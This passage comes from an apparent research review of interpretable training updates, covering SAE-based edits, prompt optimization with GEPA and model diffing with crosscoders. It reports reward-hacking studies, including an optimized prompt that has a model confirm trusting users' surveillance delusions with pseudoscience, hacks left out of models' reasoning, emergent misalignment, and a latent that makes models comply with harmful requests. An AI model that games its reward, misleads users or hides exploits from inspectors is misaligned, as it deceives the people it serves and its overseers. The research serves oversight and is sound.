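Both methods also often ruined French, Spanish and Italian. The researcher had told the AI agent running the experiment to preserve English, so the agent had put only English text in the penalty. The labels of the 16 components explain the wide damage. Only one label mentioned German alone, while thirteen described foreign or non-English text in general and another mentioned German together with Swedish and Finnish.

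Rescaling just that component reduced performance on German to chance level with about 4 German training tokens, while increasing English loss by less than 0.1. The LoRAs needed 32 tokens to do the same. In the more successful runs, the scale became negative, so the component subtracted what it had previously added. These runs left French and Spanish almost untouched, although nothing in the training objective protected them.

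But they still damaged the model's Italian. The researcher had Claude examine the component, then looked briefly at some of the text that activates it, and both checks suggested that it also responds to Italian. Someone relying on the label would have predicted that Italian would be unaffected, and only a test on Italian showed otherwise.

The low token count makes the method look more data-efficient than it is, because the decomposition and the labelling had already used other German text. The protection of French and Spanish is better evidence that the component itself matters. A rank-1 LoRA on the same single matrix needed less German text than the LoRAs on the whole model, but it still seriously damaged French, Spanish and Italian, so choosing the right matrix was not enough to protect them. The experiment did not include an SAE-based edit, which might have worked as well.

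The update in this example is very easy to read because it consists of one labelled component and one number, its scale. Setting the scale back to 1 undoes the update. But the task was to remove an ability from a very small model that writes barely coherent text, so we can learn little from the result about how much useful training this method could replace.

### Preference training through labelled latents

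SAEs provide ready-made labels for much larger models. An early prototype gave each latent of an SAE for gemma-2-2b a trainable scale, much like those in the German experiment, and trained the scales on pairs of better and worse answers. The loss fell within 20 steps, but the developer reported no benchmark results. The developer suggested using such training to check the labels. If training on helpful answers changes the scales of latents whose labels have nothing to do with helpfulness, the labels may be wrong.

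Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, took the idea further. They froze Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it and trained an adapter at one layer of each. The adapter reads the residual stream x and decides how much to strengthen or weaken each latent. If v is the list of those amounts and D holds the latents' write directions, the new residual stream is

x′ = x + Dv

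A threshold for each latent keeps most of the amounts at zero. On average, the adapter changed 95 latents per token in the smaller model and 58 in the larger one. Training used UltraFeedback, a collection of paired answers, and raised the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one.

The table compares the adapter with full fine-tuning by the same method. A lower preference loss is better, and the other columns are percentages. Win rate is how often a judge model preferred the tested model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length.

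| Model | Preference loss | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, base | 6.99 | 30.1 | 55.8 | 53.5 | 8.5 |
| 2B, full fine-tuning | 2.19 | 50.3 | 61.4 | 4.4 | – |
| 2B, latent adapter | 2.58 | 42.0 | 56.1 | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| 2B, adapter without style latents | 3.90 | 42.3 | 60.1 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 9B, base | 6.09 | 33.9 | 61.0 | 75.7 | 34.7 |
| 9B, full fine-tuning | 2.74 | 58.2 | 59.4 | 77.8 | – |
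| 9B, latent adapter | 2.46 | 43.7 | 62.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 9B, adapter without style latents | 2.62 | 40.5 | 62.8 | 18.6 | 5.6 |

The adapter learned the preferences but badly damaged the models. The 9B model lost all of its measured ability in school mathematics, which full fine-tuning preserved, and the judge almost never preferred its answers. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushed some latents to extreme values because the training had no penalty for drifting from the base model. The gains on MMLU probably came largely from formatting, since other researchers have measured the 2B model at about 52% on that test without this training.

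To see what the adapter had learned, the researchers had a language model sort the latents by their labels. One group covered style, such as punctuation and lists, and another covered matters such as honesty and safety. In the 2B model, switching off the adapter's changes to the style latents raised the preference loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while switching off its changes to the honesty and safety latents raised it only to 2.63. In the 9B model, the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 and 2.67, respectively.

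Ferrao and colleagues conclude that preference training rewards presentation as a stand-in for quality. They then trained new adapters that could not use the style latents. The new adapters scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and recovered part of the lost win rate, though the 2B version fit the preferences much less well.

This is strong evidence about what the adapter relied on but weaker evidence about ordinary preference training. The fully fine-tuned 9B model kept its mathematical ability and the adapter's model did not, so the two runs taught at least partly different things. The sorting is also uncertain, since its agreement with human judgements ranged from 0.45 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect. The latents that the 9B adapter strengthened most included some labelled as French instructions and medical statistics. These are odd choices for improving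 general answers, which by the prototype developer's reasoning is a reason to doubt the labels.

The labels also describe only what the adapter writes, not when it strengthens each latent. That depends on a large matrix of newly trained, unlabelled weights. The prototype avoids this problem because each of its latents still acts under its original condition.

*Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) uses RL to train a small network that picks one latent to amplify at each token. This produces an even simpler record, a log of every choice. Gemma 2 2B improved slightly, from 54.6% to 55.7% on GSM8K and from 52.1% to 55.4% on MMLU. Forcing the model to answer with one of the four permitted letters produced nearly all of the MMLU gain, and the chosen latents added about 0.4 points.

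On a test of refusing harmful requests, the score rose from 41.5% to 49.1%. But amplifying whichever latent was already most active gave a score of 48.0%, so the particular choices recorded in the log may have mattered less than they appear to.

### Blocking concepts during training

Labels can also specify what training must not use. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, applied this to emergent misalignment, the broad misalignment that narrow training can cause. Their method has three steps:

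1. They find candidate directions, either from an SAE or from the main differences in activity between the base model and an ordinary fine-tune.
2. They read the texts that activate each direction most and select those related to unwanted concepts, such as crime or violence.
3. They fine-tune the base model again while removing all activity along the selected directions.

The third step also blocks the training signal along those directions, so the model has to learn the task another way. The finished model then runs with nothing removed.

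When the directions came from the differences in activity, training on insecure code produced 18 times less misalignment than ordinary fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and 6 times less in Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct. Both models could still write insecure code. Directions the researchers selected by reading worked better than random ones, so the interpretation helped. The method failed on a task that required the model to distinguish two related grammar questions, because the researchers could not find separate directions for them.

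It is less clear why the method works. Setting activity along a direction to zero may itself push the model towards misalignment during training. There would then be less pressure on the model to learn misalignment, and the push would disappear when training ended. In later tests, Casademunt and colleagues separated this effect from the effect of blocking the training signal. In one model, changing the activity alone worked nearly as well as the full method. In the other, it had no effect, but blocking the signal alone recovered most of the benefit.

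Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a penalty instead of a complete block. They found 20 SAE latents in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause misalignment in the base model and reduce it in a misaligned one. For a latent that misalignment strengthens, they added to the training loss

λ · max(0, z_new − z_base)²

where z is the latent's activity in each model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Latents that misalignment weakens had the reverse penalty. Averaged over six kinds of harmful training data, this reduced misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers increased by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%.

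With more passes over the data, misalignment gradually came back even under strong penalties. It disappeared again when Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the activations at the penalised layer with the base model's, so it had apparently returned through other directions at or before that layer. Adding newly discovered latents to the penalty kept the rate of misalignment lower.

Neither method makes the update readable, because the weights that training changes have no labels. The inspector knows only which concepts were blocked or penalized during training. Both methods started from an earlier fine-tune that had already gone wrong, so they are better suited to preventing a known side effect than to discovering a new one.

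### Labels in larger models

A list of rescaled components can be precise and still misleading if the labels are wrong. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested whether Goodfire's decomposition produces meaningful components in larger models. They applied it to one weight matrix in each of three models, then asked a judge model to pick the odd one out of five texts, four that activated one component and one that activated a different component. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

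| Model | Goodfire's method | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22% | 57% |

In the two larger models, the judge did no better than chance with Goodfire's components. Removing them also changed a chosen feature no more selectively than removing random components did. Cao and colleagues got better components by tying each one to a feature in the model's activity and training it to reproduce the output of its own matrix. In Qwen3-8B, removing these components was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones.

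The comparison may be unfair to Goodfire, because Cao and colleagues ran a competing method on single matrices, while Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed a whole network at once. Even so, it means the German result may not carry over to models people use. Cao and colleagues also did not use their own components for fine-tuning.

Rescaling also cannot create a new component, even with better labels. It can only strengthen, weaken or reverse what a model already does. That may be enough for training that mostly draws out existing abilities, as much of the RL in earlier sections seems to do, but it would not be enough to teach a new language. Ferrao and colleagues accept a similar limit, since an adapter confined to an existing set of latents cannot reveal a concept that ordinary training would have created.

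In a compromise that the Goodfire researcher has so far only proposed, training could also change a component's directions, but only towards those of other components chosen in advance. An inspector would then know which components training was allowed to connect, but not exactly how it had connected them.

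## Storing what was learned in a written prompt

Prompt optimization changes only the system prompt, the written instructions a language model receives before the user's message. The weights stay fixed, so the new text is the whole update, and deleting it restores the base model. Reading the update doesn't depend on labels for the model's components, which can be wrong. Anyone can read the text in a few minutes, but predicting what the model will do with it is harder.

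### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced a method of that name, short for Genetic-Pareto. It uses language models in two roles: one does the task, and one rewrites the instructions for it. The search starts from a short prompt and two sets of training examples, one for finding improvements and one for comparing prompts. It then repeats five steps:

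1. Choose a prompt to improve. For each comparison example, GEPA finds the prompts with the highest score. It drops any prompt that another one beats overall (at least as good on every example and better on some), then picks one of the rest at random, favouring those that lead on more examples.
2. Run the task model with that prompt on a small batch of the other examples. GEPA records the model's reasoning, tool calls and score, along with any written feedback from the grader, such as a compiler's error messages.
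3. Show this record to the rewriting model, which looks for the causes of success and failure and proposes new instructions.
4. Try the new prompt on the same batch, and discard it if the average score does not rise.
5. Otherwise, score it on every comparison example and add it to the pool, noting which prompt it came from.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the comparison examples.

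Step 1 can keep a prompt as a candidate even if it is the best on only one example. Without this rule, the search tends to get stuck. On four tasks with the model Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always improving the current best prompt.

The notes from step 5 also give an inspector a history of the run. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) uses GEPA's logs to reconstruct how a mathematics prompt for a DeepSeek model developed. That history includes two proposals that failed on their batch and a later one that helped with some problems but not on average.

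### Three rewards with a deliberate flaw

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, used GEPA to study reward hacking. If the only thing training can change is a prompt, then a learned hack should appear there as an instruction. They built three settings, each with a reward that a model could exploit:

- **Hinted questions.** Half of a set of multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The model earned reward for following the hint when there was one and for answering correctly when there was not.
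- **Trusting users.** Simulated users asked about incorrect or speculative ideas. Notes from past conversations showed whether each user followed AI advice uncritically or was sceptical of it. The model earned reward for agreeing with the trusting users.
- **Word chains.** The model linked words through familiar phrases, such as "rock", "roll" and "dice" (from "rock and roll" and "roll the dice"), and then had to criticise its own chain. A language model graded the chain after reading the criticism, so admitting a weak link could cost reward.

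In each setting, they trained some models by RL and optimized prompts for others, then compared models that hacked at similar rates. They checked whether the optimized prompts described the hack and whether the RL-trained models mentioned it in their written reasoning. In all three settings, prompts that caused frequent hacking described it "in a significant majority of cases", while the RL-trained models mentioned it less consistently.

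The clearest example came from the trusting-user setting, where one optimized prompt told the model to search the notes for signs of trust and then follow one of two sets of rules, paraphrased in the table.

| | Sceptical user | Trusting user |
|---|---|---|
| Signs in the notes | Consults professionals, cross-checks facts, follows regulations | Uses advice as given, acts without review, rejects outside opinions |
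| What to tell the user | The suspicion is a delusion, a stress reaction or a mistake | The suspicion is true |
| What to cite | Psychology, stress, fatigue | Covert surveillance, quantum mechanics, hidden technology |
| What to recommend | Therapy | Encryption or shielding |

The prompt included sample answers. The one for a sceptic said there was no scientific evidence that the user's tiles were tracking them. The one for a believer confirmed that industrial surveillance was real and recommended signal-blocking pouches.

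A reader of this prompt would know whom the model was going to mislead and how. The RL-trained models only sometimes admitted in their reasoning that they did not believe the user's ideas, and very rarely mentioned treating users differently based on trust.

Biddulph and Carroll's choice of settings favours prompts in the comparison, because a model can hack in those settings without reasoning about it first. Hacks in programming tasks usually take planning, and the researchers note that such hacks tend to show up in a model's reasoning. They also knew which hack to look for, so the test does not show how often a reader without that knowledge would spot one. But prompts have another advantage whatever the setting: a single prompt covers every input, whereas an inspector has to read a model's reasoning answer by answer and may never see the rare case that matters.

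### Deleting the instructions to hack

A readable update is also easy to edit. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the instructions to hack and leave the rest, which they call sanitizing the prompt. This generally lowered the flawed reward and the rate of hacking, and improved performance on what the reward should have measured. The optimized prompts had mixed exploits with useful advice about the task, and much of that advice survived.

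Biddulph and Carroll also developed a way to shorten prompts by removing instructions that add nothing to the reward. When they shortened and then sanitized the trusting-user prompt, only two instructions remained. One was to explain that there is no scientific evidence and to cite psychology, neuroscience, stress and fatigue. The other was to give professional-sounding advice, such as seeking therapy.

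That is much better than confirming delusions, but the sanitized prompt still contains things the model learned from this particular reward. The advice about therapy matches a rule in the reward function, which gave credit for suggesting that sceptical users talk to a human. The prompt also has no exception for a user whose worry is justified. The experiment could not reveal that problem because all the simulated users had incorrect or speculative ideas, but a careful reader of the prompt might notice it.

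In a few cases, sanitizing a prompt reduced hacking without eliminating it, because phrases that looked harmless still encouraged the hack. Some hinted questions included a fake Python script that appeared to grade the answer. A prompt describing the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the answer from the script more often. In the trusting-user setting, a recommendation to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Sample answers that demonstrate a hack can also encourage it.

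Shortening a prompt first might remove some of these phrases. The jargon appears in the full trusting-user prompt but not in the shortened one, presumably because it added little while the explicit rule was still there. Biddulph and Carroll did not combine the two steps in their experiments. They expect a person could notice the odd phrases and think through their effects, which seems reasonable for a prompt of one or two pages but would be harder for a system with dozens of long prompts.

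Some effects of a prompt are very hard to guess from its wording, even when every sentence is clear. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics while leaving the task and the required answer format unchanged. The resulting prompt contained facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and it lowered accuracy from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its answers with the literal placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number. Because this search targeted harmful distractions, it shows that such prompts are possible but not how often ordinary optimization produces them.

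Evidence also suggests that most optimized prompts work through their ordinary meaning. Agrawal and colleagues tested prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B on GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model from another company. Its average score on six tasks rose from 53.0% to 62.0%, compared with 65.2% for prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Prompts that depended on a quirk of Qwen would probably have helped less. RL-trained steering vectors, by comparison, transferred unevenly even between versions of the same model.

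Sanitizing also requires someone to decide which instructions are illegitimate. *PrefPO* (2026) reports a test in which a judge model looked for prompts that gamed an instruction-following benchmark. The judge flagged 86% of the prompts from one optimizer, TextGrad, and 37% of those from PrefPO, the paper's own method. It also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, before any optimization. One of these asked for start-up ideas for developing regions and added that the answer should be in English, which the judge considered an unnecessary restriction. An automatic sanitizer with the same tendency would delete harmless instructions along with the hacks.

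### Hacks the model already had

An optimized prompt may omit a hack that the model would use anyway. Biddulph and Carroll found this in an early version of the word chains. They had asked the model to assess its chain "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but it often wrote no criticism even before optimization, so GEPA didn't need to add an instruction to leave criticism out. They fixed the problem by asking for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid, which made the model criticise its chains before optimization.

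Strictly speaking, the prompt was not incomplete in such a case, because training had not changed the behaviour. But the omission matters to a developer who wants to use prompt optimization to find flaws in a reward before running RL. Biddulph and Carroll suggest this use. If an optimized prompt contains an exploit, the developer can repair the reward and protect every model later trained on it. For word chains, that would mean removing the self-criticism before the grader sees the answer. However, a prompt without exploits is reassuring only if the starting model did not already hack, and today's models have usually been through a good deal of RL.

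### Learning from an RL-trained teacher

In two of the three settings, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as RL did. This may be because no prompt could produce the behaviour, since some strategies are hard to put into words, or because a good prompt exists and the search failed to find it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) draws the same distinction, between how much a method can express and how efficiently it searches.

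To improve the search, Biddulph and Carroll first trained a teacher model by RL on the same task, then showed its answers to GEPA's rewriting model as examples. This closed part of the gap, which suggests at least some of the shortfall came from the search. The method also worked without the teacher's written reasoning, so it could be used with a teacher that does not reason in words or whose reasoning is unintelligible.

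An overseer could use prompt optimization to examine a finished RL run by giving the teacher's answers to GEPA and reading the resulting prompt as a partial account of what RL taught. The account covers only the strategies that made it into the prompt, and the frozen-base argument applies to the prompted model but not to the teacher. Some researchers instead train models to report on their own training, which a later section covers.

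### What the restriction costs

Agrawal and colleagues found that prompt optimization worked better than RL on most of their tasks. They compared GEPA with GRPO, a common RL method, which they used to train a LoRA adapter on Qwen3 8B with 24,000 attempts at each task. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Task | Base | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
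| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Delegating work without revealing private data (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA gained 9.6 points on average and GRPO 3.7. A separate comparison in which GRPO trained every weight gave a similar result.

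Some of GEPA's advantage probably comes from the sparse prompt it started with. The original instruction for one step of the HotpotQA system was a single sentence telling the model to produce a search query from a question and a summary. GEPA's version explained that the step was meant to find documents the first search had missed. For example, if the summary described a small parish but the question was about the population of the whole region, the model should search for the region. A person could have written much of this before training began. GRPO had to learn it from scores alone, and its gain of one point after 24,000 attempts suggests that it learned very little of it.

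GEPA also had more information to learn from, because it received the grader's comments as well as the score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns that such feedback could explain fast learning whether the update is stored in a prompt or in weights. It cites work by Chang and Chen in which a simpler prompt search was competitive, though GRPO did better on some tasks. It also cites Liu and colleagues, who found RL better at discovering loopholes than methods that don't change the weights. This is a more serious problem for inspection than losing a few points of accuracy, because if RL finds exploits that a prompt search misses, the optimized prompt will make the reward look safer than it is.

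### Which tasks suit a prompt

*p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigates why prompt optimization works on some tasks and fails on others. The researchers used RL to train one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write system prompts for a second, frozen copy. Accuracy rose steadily on IFBench but stayed flat on AIME, and GEPA showed the same contrast.

Their explanation starts with how an optimizer compares prompts. Suppose it tries N system prompts on one question and samples M answers with each. If pₙ is the true chance of a correct answer with prompt n, and p̄ is the average of these chances, the expected variance of the N measured scores is

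[(N − 1)/N²] Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) Σₙ (pₙ − p̄)²

The sum on the left comes from luck in sampling the answers, and the sum on the right comes from real differences between the prompts, which are the only thing an optimizer can learn from. If two prompts have true success rates of 60% and 50% and each is tested on one answer, luck contributes 0.1225 and the real difference contributes 0.0025, so the better prompt is almost impossible to identify. With 100 answers each, luck contributes about 0.0012, half as much as the real difference.

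Real differences between prompts were larger than differences due to chance on IFBench, but smaller on AIME. When Gao and colleagues trained on ten AIME problems one at a time, reward rose more on the problems where the real differences between prompts were larger.

Adding more problems reduces the effect of luck, but it can also hide real differences between prompts. If one prompt helps with geometry and hurts on algebra, and another does the reverse, the two look identical on a mixed set. Gao and colleagues therefore kept only the two AIME problems on which prompts differed most. Training on those two produced a system prompt that did better than GEPA's prompt and carried over to other reasoning benchmarks and to a larger Qwen model.

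Prompt optimization sometimes helps with mathematics. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek reasoning model's score on 250 MATH-500 problems from 85.2% to 90.8%, a gain of 14 problems, and that answers arrived 30% faster on average. Hand-improved prompts gained two points, which was not statistically significant. The GEPA result comes from one optimization run, so another run might not find an equally good prompt.

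The variance argument suggests that a prompt search is likely to catch hacks that work the same way on many examples, such as following every hint, because they create large and consistent differences between prompts. The differences will be much harder to detect if a model needs a different trick for each problem or rarely gets the chance to cheat. GEPA keeps prompts that score best on even a single example, which might help, though nobody seems to have tested this on rare hacks.

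Developers can also combine prompts with ordinary RL. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) describes a set-up in which GEPA repeatedly updates a collection of prompts while GRPO trains the weights. The prompts then contain only part of what was learned, and removing them no longer restores the base model.

### A proposal for finding what the prompt leaves out

When a prompt reproduces only some of what RL taught, the rest remains in the RL-trained model's weights. One untested proposal is to compare that model with the base model running on the optimized prompt. Researchers would give both models the same inputs, average the difference in their internal activity, and use an SAE to look for recognisable features in it. Or they could train a LoRA adapter to make the prompted model imitate the RL-trained one, then study the adapter's vectors. If either method suggested that the prompt was missing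 something, they could add it, run GEPA again and repeat the comparison.

This would leave the inspector with a smaller difference to explain than that between the RL-trained model and the base model alone. The inspector could also measure how much the two models' behaviour differs by comparing the probabilities they give to the same answers. But a prompt and a weight update can produce the same behaviour through different internal activity, so part of the internal difference might not affect what the model does. If the adapter's rank were above 1, its units would also be arbitrary, and the SAE might miss features that RL had added.

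## Comparing a model before and after unrestricted training

The proposed comparison of internal activity to find what a prompt leaves out is a form of model diffing. Model diffing also works when training can change every weight. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares it to the diff tools programmers use to review only the changed lines of a large program.

Model diffing doesn't reduce capability, because it places no limit on training. But the frozen-base argument no longer applies, because the change can be anywhere in the model. Each tool also detects only the kinds of difference it can represent.

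### One dictionary for two models

Separate SAEs for the two models would produce two dictionaries, and someone would then have to work out which entries correspond. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses one dictionary for both. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, write it in this form:

z = sparse( ½(E_base x_base + E_new x_new) )

x̂_base = D_base z, x̂_new = D_new z

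Here x_base and x_new are the two models' activity vectors at the same token of the same text. The encoders E turn them into a single list of latent activations z, and "sparse" sets most of the list to zero. Each model's decoder D then reconstructs that model's activity from the shared list. So every latent i has one activation, zᵢ, but writes two directions: bᵢ in the base model and nᵢ in the new one. In its original form, training minimised

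‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_new − x̂_new‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(‖bᵢ‖ + ‖nᵢ‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third keeps the list sparse by charging each latent for its activation times the lengths of its two directions. After training, researchers use those lengths to judge whether a latent is new:

Rᵢ = ‖nᵢ‖ / (‖bᵢ‖ + ‖nᵢ‖)

The relative decoder norm compares how strongly the two models use a latent. A value of 0.5 means that both models use it equally, a value near 1 means that it matters almost only in the new model, and a value near 0 suggests that it represents something training removed.

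### Latents that only look new

As Kassem and colleagues recount, Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that the sparsity penalty distorts this measure. The distortion can take two forms, shrinkage and latent decoupling, and both result from the loss.

Shrinkage happens because the penalty pulls every contribution towards zero. Suppose a feature truly contributes an amount t to a model's activity and the crosscoder gives it a contribution c. Minimising (t − c)² + λc gives c = t − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. If λ = 0.6 and a feature contributes 1.0 in the new model and 0.3 in the base model, the crosscoder assigns them 0.7 and 0, so R is 1 and the feature looks entirely new. The correct value of R is 0.77, because the base model already had the feature and training strengthened it.

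Decoupling happens because the penalty is no lower for a shared latent than for separate ones. If both models contain the same concept at strength 1, the penalty is λ(1 + 1) for one shared latent and λ + λ for two separate latents, one for each model. The crosscoder may learn either version. If it learns separate latents, it would look to an inspector as if one concept had disappeared and another had appeared.

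The fix was to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, a fixed number per token on average. BatchTopK doesn't penalize a latent's size, so it doesn't shrink small contributions to zero. It also counts two separate latents as two activations and a shared latent as one, which favors sharing.

That preference for sharing can hide real changes. Because a shared latent reduces the error in both models and a new latent reduces it in only one, the limited places tend to go to shared latents. Two papers from 2026 propose corrections, one for narrow fine-tunes and one for models with different architectures.

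### Crosscoders for narrow fine-tunes

Kassem and colleagues reserve 80% of the dictionary for differences and add a term to the loss that only those latents can reduce:

‖(x_new − x_base) − (D_new − D_base)z′‖²

Here z′ is the list z with the shared latents set to zero. The term forces the crosscoder to predict the difference between the models directly, even when that difference is small compared with the rest of their activity. To make differences more common in the data, the researchers also had the base model answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, and ran both models on all the answers.

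They tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known quirk to test methods for finding it. In each, they took the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms and added or subtracted the latents' directions while the model answered unrelated questions. They repeated this in the base model and read the texts that activated each latent most. The table gives the main effects.

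| What training taught | Model | Effect of steering with the recovered latents |
|---|---|---|
| False facts about baking cakes | Llama, 8B | The model discusses baking unprompted, and the base model agrees that ovens should be preheated to 450°F |
| False claims about a Kansas abortion vote | Llama, 8B | Claims about voters' approval appear in unrelated answers |
| A game of hinting at the word "gold" | Gemma 2, 9B | The model gives riddle-like hints but does not say the word |
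| A liking for cats, learned from number sequences | Qwen2.5, 7B | Effects on unrelated prompts are weak, but subtracting makes the model say it has no favourite animal |
| Bad medical, financial or sports advice (six models) | Llama 3.1, 8B, and Qwen2.5, 7B | Adding the latent causes misaligned answers in both the base and fine-tuned models |

A second latent in the six misaligned models controlled refusals. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. This shows what diffing can add to ordinary tests, since an inspector looking only for bad advice could easily have missed it.

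The researchers report that the method succeeded on all ten organisms. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and a plain BatchTopK crosscoder on four or five (the paper gives both numbers for one setting). The failures were misses, in which no candidate latent affected the known behaviour, although Kassem and colleagues call them "false positives".

A better check for false alarms was to compare two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms for non-shared latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false differences. By default, the training text included each organism's fine-tuning data, which an outside inspector might not have, but leaving it out reportedly made no qualitative difference.

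Steering the base model by adding the main latent strongly induced misalignment, but subtracting the latent from the fine-tuned model had a weaker effect in reducing it. Kassem and colleagues suggest that the latent mainly amplifies harmful answers. Alternatively, the fine-tuned models may also have relied on changes the latent did not capture.

### Comparing models that share no base

An evaluator who lacks the base model might still compare a new model with a different one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek version of Qwen3-8B. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the latents into three groups: shared, exclusive to model A and exclusive to model B. Writing S for the shared group, the main part of its loss is

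‖x_A − D_A z_(A and S)‖² + ‖x_B − D_B z_(B and S)‖²

A latent in group A is never used to reconstruct model B, so its relative norm for A is exactly 1 by design. In an ordinary crosscoder, even the 500 most Llama-specific latents had an average relative norm of only 0.89.

The researchers first tried the method on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. It recovered more of those 102 than the older designs did, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. It also wrongly marked more shared concepts as exclusive, or learned latents that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this tradeoff for safety work, where missing a difference is usually worse than raising a false alarm. But the researchers choose the size of the exclusive groups, and training may fill them even if the models do not differ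 that much.

In the real models, they found a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, a Llama latent for American exceptionalism and a GPT-OSS latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Steering with the Qwen latent increased or decreased censorship on sensitive topics. Adding the Llama latent produced assertions of American superiority, but subtracting it had no interpretable effect. An ordinary crosscoder trained on the same pair yielded only one broad, less exclusive version of the Communist Party latent.

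As a check independent of the crosscoder, they trained a linear map from one model's activity to the other's. They steered the first model with a latent and the second with the mapped direction, and a judge model rated how similar the effects were. The new method had more exclusive latents whose effects could not be transferred than the other method did. Shared latents transferred about equally well under both methods.

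Comparing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, cannot isolate the effect of a single training run. The two differ in architecture, pretraining data and every later stage of training, and a political latent found in only one of them could come from any of these differences.

### The average difference on unrelated text

A much simpler method needs no dictionary at all. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the difference in a middle layer at each of the first five token positions:

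δ̄ⱼ = average of (h_new,j − h_base,j)

They interpreted each average in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that normally makes a model repeat a token, and recorded which tokens the model predicted instead. They also used it as a steering vector in the fine-tuned model.

For the Qwen model that had learned to like cats from number sequences, the tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote one that included a cat-themed coffee. Neither the ordinary text nor the training data was about cats, so the trace must have come from how training changed the model.

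To measure how useful these traces were, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 model organisms had learned. The models had 1 to 32 billion weights. Other agents could only question the original and trained versions of each model. A grader scored each description from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant that the agent identified the general topic or type of behaviour.

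| Agent's access | Graded 2 or higher | Graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions only | 39% | 1% |

The traces therefore showed the subject of a fine-tune very well, but its content much less well. An agent might learn that a model had been trained on baking but not which false facts it had absorbed. For the misaligned models, the activation differences alone revealed the misaligned data or the odd behaviour in three of six cases. A different grader learned about as much from Kassem and colleagues' latents together with steered answers, except for the cat-loving model, where the interactive agent did better.

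To test causation, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the new model's activity that lay along δ̄ with the base model's:

h′ = P h_base + (I − P) h_new

P keeps only the component along δ̄, and I − P keeps everything else. In three models trained on false facts, the replacement made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse. In two of them, it also improved predictions on ordinary text. The third had changed so much that replacing its activity along almost any direction did some damage. The researchers conclude that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can reduce its error by shifting its predictions towards cakes in every context, much as if training had added a steering vector.

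### Whether the test models are too easy

This explanation implies that the traces should fade when the training data varies more, and in Minder and colleagues' tests they did. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts reduced the traces substantially, and with equal numbers of each, no agent averaged above 2. Broad training of the kind that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. The researchers therefore warn that model organisms may be unrealistically easy to inspect. (*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, which examines crosscoders, does report useful insights into chat training, so broad training is not beyond every kind of diffing.)

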